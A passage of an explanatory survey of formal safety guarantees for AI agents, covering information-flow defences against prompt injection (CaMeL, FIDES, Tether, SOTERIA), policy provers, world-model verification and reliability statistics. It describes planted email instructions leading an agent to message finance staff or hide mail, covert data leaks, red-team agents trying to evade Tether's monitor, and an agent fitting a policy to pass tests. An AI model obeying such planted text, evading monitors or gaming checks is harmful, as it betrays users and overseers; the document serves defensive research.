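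The guarantee also holds for attacks that AgentDojo doesn't contain. A new and more persuasive text can change what the quarantined model returns, but the output still carries the labels of the notes. This is the advantage over using a second model to look for planted instructions. Willison considers a detector that catches 99 percent of attacks useless for security, because attackers will look for the remaining one percent.

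The 77 percent figure, however, depends on the benchmark. CaMeL works poorly when the plan must depend on data that the privileged model can't see. For example, to write a program for the request "Do what this email asks", the privileged model would have to read the email. At a company whose employees often make such requests, the success rate would fall by more than seven percentage points.

Debenedetti and colleagues say they have not fully solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who must approve many actions may stop reading the requests. CaMeL also doesn't prevent planted text from making a summary false, as long as the summary goes only to people who are allowed to read it. Some information can escape without appearing in any message. For example, if a program contacts an outside server once for every item in a confidential list, the server's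 owner can count the items. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels whatever depends on the outcome of a condition or the length of a loop. This mode closes some of these leaks but blocks more harmless programs.

### Planning with labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which also labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, as ordinary agents do, instead of having to write the whole program in advance. FIDES stores each untrusted result under a name, outside the planner's view. The planner can pass a stored result to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether an email is a complaint.

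If that isn't enough, the planner may read the stored result. From then on, the planner's entire working memory counts as untrusted, and so does every call it makes. The policy can block calls with serious consequences, such as sending mail, and still allow harmless ones.

This lets the agent carry out part of a request such as "Do what this email asks." If the email asks for a meeting, the agent can read it, look up free times and show them to the employee, but it can't send the invitation itself. CaMeL would have to refuse the request or guess at a plan, while FIDES lets the agent start and removes some of its tools along the way. FIDES therefore suits tasks where each step depends on the last result. CaMeL suits tasks that end with a consequential action, if the privileged model can plan the steps in advance. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes a broad range of AgentDojo's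 tasks while enforcing its guarantees.

### Policy engines

Both systems need a *policy engine*, a program that checks each call against written rules and allows or refuses it. A policy engine can also work on its own, checking the calls of an ordinary agent. People write its rules in a language such as Cedar, or a language model translates the company's prose rules into such a language.

The rules also have to change, because an agent that works for hours will eventually need something they forbid, such as access to a supplier's website, and will ask for permission. A person who reviews dozens of these proposals a day can easily overlook one that permits more than it appears to. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) introduces a prover for OpenShell that is meant to help with this review. It uses the Z3 solver and follows earlier work at Amazon's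 cloud division, where engineers proved properties of access policies.

The basic question to the solver is whether one policy is contained in another. Let new(r) mean that the proposed policy allows the request r, and limit(r) that r lies within bounds the company has fixed in advance. The solver looks for an r such that

new(r) is true and limit(r) is false.

Suppose the company's limit is that agents may read from the supplier's website but never write to it, and the agent proposes a rule that allows "requests to the supplier's website". The solver finds that this rule would permit a request that writes to the site, which violates the limit. If the agent adds "read only" to the rule, the solver finds no violation. The company can then accept the change, because the solver's check covers every possible request, including those that no reviewer would have thought of.

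Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a similar tool for rules in Google's Common Expression Language, also based on Z3. It is meant for policies that AI agents write. An agent may fit its policy so closely to the existing tests that the policy passes them all but fails in use.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell in ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions with agents that tried to get write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions on the agents' proposals and wrongly approved one that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and none of the agents wrote to the repository. This supports having a conventional program check an AI reviewer's decisions. It is weak evidence for the prover in particular, because the approved proposal was malformed and a simple format check might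 have rejected it.

A containment proof covers each request separately. *Tether* points out that Cedar and OpenShell are stateless, meaning they give the same request the same answer whatever the agent did before. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that Amazon released in August 2026, can take earlier tool calls into account, so it could stop an agent from sending mail after opening a confidential file. But it doesn't label the files, and each rule can follow data through only a fixed number of copies.

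### Labels that follow a file

Tether, Google DeepMind's monitor for command-line agents, does keep labels on files. In its main example, a file with a company's server inventory has the label "Sensitive" and a status report has the label "Public". The agent may upload only public files to an outside website. It proposes three commands:

| Command | The report's label before | Verdict | The report's label after |
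|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | Public until step 2, now Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a stateless engine would have to allow both or refuse both. Tether can tell them apart because the copy changed the report's label. The rule for a copy is essentially

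label(copy) = the stricter of label(original) and label(folder),

where label(folder) is the label of the copy's location. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report, the same rule applies twice, so the number of copies makes no difference.

The agent's working memory has its own label. Copying a file leaves this label unchanged, because the contents never reach the model. If the agent displays the inventory, however, its memory becomes "Sensitive", and so does whatever it writes afterwards. An agent that works for days without being restarted will therefore be allowed to do less and less, unless an authorised person can lower labels.

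To determine what a command does, Tether runs it on a disposable copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. It holds back each outgoing network request until it has confirmed that the policy allows everything the command has done so far. Tether makes the command's changes permanent if the policy allows all of its actions, and discards them otherwise. When a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether can't detect whether the script used the first file in writing the second, so it treats the second as if it were based on the first.

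The policy in the tests had 24 rules. Tether's developers stated seven invariants for it, for example that "Secret" data never leaves the local network. A language model wrote proofs that the invariants hold in runs of any length, and Lean checked them. The proofs don't cover the inference, so the trusted base includes the inference program, the operating system's kernel, the tool that records the requests and the program that holds back network traffic. To test the inference, the developers generated scripts that move data in many ways. They also had an AI agent try to get around the monitor on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions, as the developers fixed gaps such as a missing rule for files with two names.

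### How much of the agents' behaviour Tether covers

In the main evaluation, Tether's developers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for agents that do programming and system administration. Some of the agents had a harmful side task. The developers compared Tether with Auto Mode, in which an Anthropic language model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode first with its usual instructions and then with Tether's policy added to them.

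| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | False alarms, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Tether was the only monitor that blocked every attack. Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script does. On LinuxArena, however, Auto Mode with the policy missed only two of 145 harmful runs and raised a third as many false alarms.

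The 344 runs in *Tether* include only those harmful benchmark runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind the monitor can represent. The paper leaves out attacks that work through databases or through background programs that continue after the command ends. It also leaves out attacks in which no data goes anywhere it shouldn't, such as a harmful change to code in a file the agent was supposed to edit. The developers had to drop runs they couldn't replay, for instance because they couldn't simulate an outside service.

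The developers say that 28.2 percent of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena involve harm that can be recognised only by reading the content. Another 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, involve databases or background programs. These appear to be percentages of the replayable runs outside the main evaluation, though the wording is not entirely clear. Tether can stop database and background activity by forbidding it altogether or asking the user each time, but many legitimate programming tasks need a database.

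The false-alarm rates are probably somewhat optimistic too. The developers used a language model to refine the policy, testing it repeatedly on benchmark traces until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. A company that writes a policy for its own agents and tries it on new tasks should expect more false alarms at first. Of the 74 false alarms in the evaluation, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven from connections to undeclared websites. One could defend those refusals. The other 17 came mostly from searches through the whole disk, which open every file, including the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

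Tether can read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to the simulated services in its tests, and its method of recording requests slows programs down noticeably. Both limits affect deployment, but the developers name existing techniques that could solve them.

### Plans that a program checks in advance

When a monitor blocks a tool call, the agent has to find another way, and it may already have done something it can't undo. For example, an airline's agent might cancel a customer's flight and only then be blocked from booking the replacement. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool.

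People first turn the company's policy into formulas, with a language model's help, and compare the result with the policy clause by clause. One rule is that the agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer hasn't yet taken any of the flights. As a formula, this becomes

for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and found no flight taken.

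For each task, the agent writes a plan with branches, such as "look up the reservation; if the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago, cancel it; otherwise refuse". An automatic verifier called Dafny then checks that every tool receives valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck between steps, and that every path obeys the policy. The plan above fails the third check because it never tests whether the customer has already flown. The agent gets an explanation and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

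Larger plans reuse smaller ones. If Dafny has already verified a plan for cancellations and another for refunds, it needs only their contracts to check a plan that combines them, as with the car's components.

The agent can still depart from a verified plan, and sometimes it runs out of attempts before the whole plan passes verification. A monitor therefore checks every tool call against the same formulas during the task. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the remaining steps of the plan and can choose another branch.

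He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. All of its runs followed the rules, while the best result among the other methods was 93 percent. The monitor refuses any call that would violate the formulas, and He and colleagues define compliance by those same formulas, so a perfect score is expected if the software works. More interestingly, SOTERIA completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternative, with gains of between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points. Safety measures reduce the number of tasks the agent completes in several of the systems above, but here a plan that obeys the rules apparently also helps the agent get through a complicated procedure.

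SOTERIA and CaMeL address different dangers. SOTERIA's rules govern the order of steps and the origin of values. For example, a refund amount must depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. These rules keep an agent within company procedure, but they protect against a planted instruction only if one of them forbids the instructed action. CaMeL prevents a planted instruction from adding any steps to the agent's plan, but it doesn't check whether the original plan includes every step that company procedure requires.

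### Harm through permitted actions

With all these defences in place, the office agent can still give an employee the wrong figure if it misreads a table or relies on a false statement in an email. The rules about tools and labels do not block the answer, because it goes only to someone who is allowed to see it.

An attacker can also use permitted actions. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn against treating internal email as safe. A planted instruction could make the agent email someone in the finance department in the employee's name, asking them to approve a payment or ignore an alert. It could also make the agent delete an urgent message or move it to a folder the employee never opens. None of these actions moves the confidential file or violates the invariant about outside recipients.

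The designer can cover some of this by adding invariants. If labels also record whether data is trustworthy, as they do in CaMeL, FIDES and Tether, the mail tool can block messages with untrusted content from going out in the employee's name, or add a warning for the recipient. Another rule can let the agent suggest deleting mail but not delete it. Each of these rules prevents a particular kind of harm but makes the agent somewhat less convenient to use.

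Recognising other harms requires a judgement about meaning. Tether's developers suggest adding a language model that recognises, for example, a malicious change to a program, and reporting what it finds to the policy engine as an action. The engine's decision would then be correct whenever the model classifies the change correctly. This guarantee is conditional, as usual, but nobody knows how to prove the assumption that the model classifies correctly, and an attacker will try to make it false.

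### Asking the user

Nearly all these systems can ask a person when the rules don't settle a case. This makes the agent far more useful, because it can then send a confidential file to the auditors after an employee agrees. It also changes what the designer can promise. The invariant becomes

no message to an outside address contains confidential data, unless a user approved that message.

This still holds if the user approves everything, but it then protects little. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired from a long flight. An employee who sees the same question thirty times a day is less likely than he was to notice an attack.

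If attacks are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly needless questions. Across both benchmarks, Tether raised false alarms in 4.7 percent of harmless runs. Suppose one run in a thousand is an attack. In 100,000 runs, a monitor with this false-alarm rate would stop about 4,700 harmless ones. Even if it also stopped all 100 attacks, about 98 percent of its alarms would be false. Employees would learn that "yes" is almost always the right answer.

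The form of the question also matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that reviewing an email is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant, and that even a careful reader can miss data an attacker has hidden in a message. A conventional program should therefore write the question and include the recipient's full address and the name and label of every file that contributed to the message. If the agent writes the question, the planted instruction that led it to write the email can also lead it to describe the email in reassuring terms.

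## Proving actions safe against a model of the world

The office agent's monitor checks an email's recipient and labels, but these checks don't cover what happens once somebody reads the email. An employee may act on a wrong figure, or a customer may follow bad advice about a medicine. To rule out such consequences in advance, the designer needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.

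*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing AI safety in general on such models. In the paper's terms, a *guaranteed safe* system comes with a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system satisfies the specification in the model. The model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate those it can't describe exactly. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk the specification allows.

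Their main argument is that tests alone can't justify high confidence, and they compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison makes AI look a little easier to make safe than it is, because engineers know roughly what loads a bridge will carry, and traffic doesn't seek out a bridge's weak points.

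### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on its own scale, so equal numbers in different columns do not mean equal strength.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | People judge the system | Ad hoc tests |
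| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models made by people | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics | Logic in which neural networks interpret some terms | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
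| 5 | None needed; the proof covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what is still uncovered |
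| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Testing a chatbot by trying to make it misbehave is near the bottom of all three scales. Auto Mode, the language model that reviewed agents' commands in the comparison with Tether, reaches level 2 for its specification when it has a written policy.

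The safe following distance has a hand-written specification (level 3) and a proof that people can read (level 10). Its world model is harder to place because Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at level 4 or 5, but by their own definitions, equations that experts have checked but nobody has derived from fundamental physics belong at level 3. The world model for a mail gateway that blocks confidential data comes close to level 5, because the proof needs no assumptions about the world outside the company's computers.

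### Checking a proposed action

The AI proposes either a single action or a *policy*, a rule that fixes its action in every situation. The verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow. If it can show that the risk is within the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system refuses it or, in a car, switches to a fallback controller. Like a Simplex monitor, the verifier can check a proposal without any information about how the AI arrived at it.

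ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), which set out a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives a condition for deployment that is essentially

for every C in I, the probability of an unsafe run starting from C is at most p,

where I is the set of all plausible initial conditions. There may be infinitely many of these, and infinitely many runs from each, so the verifier can't go through them one by one.

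A suitable function of the state can replace the search. Suppose a drone hovers k metres from a wall. In the world model, it moves one metre away from the wall each second with probability 3/4, and a gust pushes it one metre closer with probability 1/4. Take the function

V(k) = (1/3)ᵏ.

At the wall, V is 1. Everywhere else, its average value one second later equals its value now:

(3/4)·V(k + 1) + (1/4)·V(k − 1) = V(k).

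The average of V over all possible flights therefore never rises. Flights that end in a crash contribute 1 each to this average, so the probability of ever crashing can't exceed the value of V at the start. For a drone that starts at 10 metres, this probability is at most 1 in 59,049, however long it flies. A function that never rises on average is called a *supermartingale*, and checking that V is one takes a line of algebra.

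Such functions are hard to find for realistic systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann proposes training neural networks to serve as certificates of this kind. A small trusted program would then check them.

### When several world models remain plausible

The drone's guarantee depends on how likely gusts are. If the probability of a gust is 0.4 instead of 0.25, the risk of a crash from 10 metres is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 percent, roughly a thousand times higher. A designer who knows only that the probability is at most 0.4 can use V(k) = (2/3)ᵏ. This function never rises on average for any gust probability in that range, even if the probability changes from second to second. The same certificate therefore covers all these world models, but it only guarantees the bound for the worst one, where the gust probability is always 0.4.

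Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly. The model lists the actions a person might take without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. The following-distance rule already does this for the driver ahead, who may brake at any rate up to 8 m/s².

The designer can also weight the models by the evidence. Bayesian inference assigns each model T a probability P(T | D) given the data D. Suppose the car's computer assigns a probability of 0.9 to a dry road, 0.09 to a damp one and 0.01 to an icy one, and that a planned manoeuvre would have a 0.0001 percent chance of causing a crash on a dry road, 0.01 percent on a damp one and 5 percent on an icy one. The weighted average is about 0.05 percent, while the worst case is 5 percent. If the limit is 0.1 percent, the car may carry out the manoeuvre when the limit applies to the average, but not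 when it applies to the worst case.

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues analysed a compromise in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The system takes the worst case only over theories that the evidence hasn't nearly ruled out. If the true theory starts with probability w, the chance that its probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. By considering every theory above that threshold, the system includes the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.001, so the car has to allow for ice until its measurements of the road's grip bring the probability of ice below one in a thousand.

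Both methods assume that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, nothing limits the harm, so a designer who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of this can't put the overall bound below 1 percent. No verifier can check that estimate, which is a judgement about what the designer may have overlooked.

Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

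(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ten steps a second and ε equal to one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 96.5 percent for an hour's drive but under 3 percent for 100 hours. The real record would probably be far better because most errors would be harmless, but the guarantee doesn't account for that.

Exact Bayesian inference is also usually too slow. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate P(T | D) and get closer to the true value with more training. But convergence in the limit gives no bound today unless someone can also calculate the remaining error.

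### The claim that proof is the only path

In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that controlling AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) requires mathematical proof of safety. They reason that a much more intelligent system might get around any safeguard that relies on outwitting it, but that no amount of intelligence would let it do what is mathematically impossible. AI could find the safety proofs, and people would need to trust only a proof checker of a few hundred lines.

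The plan Dalrymple and colleagues describe starts with simple hardware, such as sensors, memory and processors. Each device comes with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers combine these devices into larger systems, whose proofs build on those of the parts. Where possible, conventional programs replace neural networks, and AI tools write these programs or extract them from trained networks. AI chips could come with a proof that they stop working outside a permitted area or after a certain date.

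The argument from impossibility is sound, but a proof about a physical system establishes only what is impossible in the model. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof does not rule this out if it assumes that memory keeps its values until a program changes them. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to cover the physics, which would close the known gaps but make the guarantee depend on the physical model.

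To show that proof is the *only* path, they would also have to rule out every other one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which both co-wrote, doesn't attempt this. It recommends a range of methods, including tests, and describes another way researchers might get guarantees, by extracting an understandable policy from a network and proving its safety directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect this is often harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are simpler than a good chess player, but they leave the question open.

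### Missing models and missing data

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data on initial conditions to derive strong guarantees about the real world. He finds it puzzling that advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have understood for decades.

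Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If a list of sequences defines those pathogens, the machine can check every order against the list, and a proof about its software is feasible. But they also describe an AI that would verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, which requires a model of what an unfamiliar sequence does in the human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that a proof about biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and that the function of much human genetic material is still unknown.

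Missing data are a more serious problem when errors grow. A car's steering keeps correcting its position, so a proof can start from a range of possible positions and that range stays small. In a weather forecast, the range of possible states widens. If an error doubles every two days, it is about a thousand times larger after 20 days, and the model can then rule out almost no outcomes.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This avoids overstating the guarantee but can leave it too weak to use. A proof that a new organism is harmful with probability at most 60 percent would be useless. They also argue that an AI could seize control only if it could plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs only one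 plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's own model may also be impossible for people to inspect.

Their best reply is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. Dickson's objection still limits what such a proof is worth, because the proof can't be more reliable than the beliefs it starts from.

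The designer can reduce the problem by choosing a narrow domain, where the model needs to describe only what matters to the specification. Approval can also expire after a fixed period, so that the verifier has to approve the system again with fresh data. This shortens the time the model has to predict, but the check does not cover harm that appears after the period ends.

Finally, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system when they disagree. For the drone, the monitor would need about 100 seconds of observation to tell a gust probability of 0.4 from one of 0.25 with a 5 percent chance of error either way. That is fast enough if the drone starts far from the wall. Monitoring doesn't help with a single irreversible action, such as releasing an engineered organism, because the first wrong prediction may lead to disaster.

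AI developers also use "world model" for networks that learn to predict what a camera will see next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why good predictions aren't enough for safety assurance. A network may learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision without representing the causal effect of worsening visibility on safety. For example, people drive more slowly in fog, so a network trained on their journeys might predict few serious crashes in fog. That prediction would be wrong for a car that doesn't slow down.

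### Specifying harm

A world model lets a specification refer to outcomes, including harm, as well as to messages and commands. Joseph Halpern and others have proposed formal definitions of harm that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to the AI doing nothing.

Such a definition still needs a measure of harm, and the AI may search thousands of plans for one that satisfies the definition. If a hospital's specification limits the number of recorded injuries, a plan that leads staff to record fewer injuries will pass. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that works well under normal conditions stops working once somebody optimises for it.

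A specification learned from people's choices may be wrong, because many kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, and even unlimited data of those kinds would not settle which is right. A proof could then show that the AI respects preferences nobody has. A very cautious specification, such as one requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, may leave it with nothing useful to do.

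Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal specification too. They suggest requiring the AI to satisfy several plausible specifications, and using AI tools to find cases where two of them conflict so that people can decide those cases. This should work for tasks with a limited range of outcomes, such as keeping a robot out of people's way. It is much less promising for a general chatbot, because almost every answer influences the reader and nobody has specified which influences are acceptable.

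### Cost against unproved systems

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace generally capable AI, partly because developers who restricted themselves to it would be uncompetitive. A company that waits for a world model may lose customers to competitors.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that progress in AI could make proofs substantially easier to produce, and that the work is spread over many systems. Developers have to repeat tests for every new AI, but they can reuse good specifications and verification methods, though only within a domain. A car company can use its model of braking for years, but that model doesn't help prove anything about medicines, so a developer of general-purpose AI would have to repeat the work for each domain.

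### What ARIA's programme has built and dropped

ARIA has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024, with £59 million. It originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA3 Call for Proposal* promised demonstrations in areas such as energy, transport, telecommunications and healthcare. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received funding for this part.

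The theoretical work has gone furthest in the original direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list from August 2026 contains 22 projects, 15 active and 7 closed, on a common mathematical language for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. One of the 22 concerns supermartingale certificates.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities a specialised team was supposed to develop. The money went to software tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal models and proofs.

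Ammann, who succeeded him, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the existing projects on physical applications will finish, but ARIA dropped the planned second round. It says rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This supports the objection about cost, since developers released powerful systems without waiting for anyone to build a gatekeeper. It isn't evidence that the mathematics failed, and ARIA says its conviction in the programme's vision is unchanged.

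Eight new projects share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals describes a further round in which teams are to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Dalrymple's favourite idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

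ARIA's published figures cover effort and funding. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. But ARIA reports no bound on the probability of harm for any working system, so the central promise of 2024 has not yet been demonstrated. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

### Domains with good enough models

The best world models are of software and digital hardware, because engineers build a processor to follow a written description rather than having to discover one. The usual descriptions still leave out timing and physical effects such as Rowhammer. ARIA has moved its demonstrations to this area.

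The equations of motion for cars, aircraft and simple robots are accurate enough for a proof over short periods within a well-chosen operational domain, if the designer allows for weak brakes and strong winds. They can't be used to predict what a camera will see. Power grids and factories are an intermediate case, because engineers know the physics of the equipment well but the behaviour of customers and operators less well. A proof for these systems has to allow for a wide range of human behaviour.

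Useful models of epidemics, the climate and the economy exist, but they could not support a proof that an intervention is safe. Ammann includes these domains in her plans and says that verification there may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Some of the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give are far from achievable for the same reason, including a medical agent that needs a model of the human body and a climate agent whose geoengineering would be verified as safe for ecosystems. The office agent's designer can model the company's files, accounts and network well enough for a proof, but not how people will act on the emails they receive.

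## How much the combined guarantee is worth

Whoever approves the car will want to know how likely it is to hit the one ahead. The proof about the following distance rules out a collision only while its assumptions hold, so the remaining risk comes from false assumptions and from mistakes in the specification or the proof. Someone has to estimate these risks, and tests are the obvious source of data.

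### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If it really fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ.

If each of n independent trials has probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is below 5 percent once np exceeds 3. A tester who sees none can therefore rule out failure probabilities above 3/n with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 300 operations can claim only that the risk is below about 1 percent.

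For failures that could destroy an aircraft, the usual limit is one per billion hours of flight. By the same rule, showing this takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper also considers fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

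Simulation is faster than road testing, since a million simulated cars can drive 3 billion hours in about four months, but the result is only as good as the simulation of conditions such as fog. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

Even a modest claim requires that the trials resemble real use and that someone recognises every failure. The figure 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire in later calculations. For example, if engineers have tried a fallback controller only 30 times without a failure, the bound on its failure probability is 10 percent. A designer who reads this as an estimate may reject a good fallback only because it has had few tests.

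### A complex channel and a simple one

Running two systems side by side may not get round the limit, because both may fail together. Suppose each fails on one *demand* in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as when the car ahead brakes hard. The chance that both fail on the same demand is one in a million only if their failures are independent.

Programs that different people write separately don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, mainly because some inputs are hard for every version. If 1 percent of inputs come from foggy conditions, and each of two systems fails on 10 percent of those and on no others, each system fails on one input in 1,000. If their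 failures within fog are independent, both fail on one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. It came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

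Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

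= p_A × p_B.

The last step works because B's imperfection is the same on every demand, so knowing about it doesn't help predict whether A will fail on a particular one. Knowing that B fails on that demand would help, because it suggests fog. The derivation also pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

In the car, A is the learned driving program and B is the monitor with its braking program. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Testing that claim directly would take about 300,000 demands without a failure, while testing the claim that A fails on one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

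The formula has several conditions. Either channel must be able to make the system safe by itself, and the two must share nothing else that can fail. The value of p_A has to come from demands like those in real use. Perfection also refers to what safety really requires, which the written specification may misstate, so a proof is strong evidence of perfection but doesn't settle it. (No claim of literal perfection is necessary. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that a failure is unlikely in the lifetime of a whole fleet.)

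Finally, the derivation treats p_A and p_B as known, but people have to estimate them, and whatever makes one estimate too low may also make the other too low. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the requirements well, in which case p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001, or badly, in which case they are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is 1.8 in 100,000, almost twice the product of the averages.

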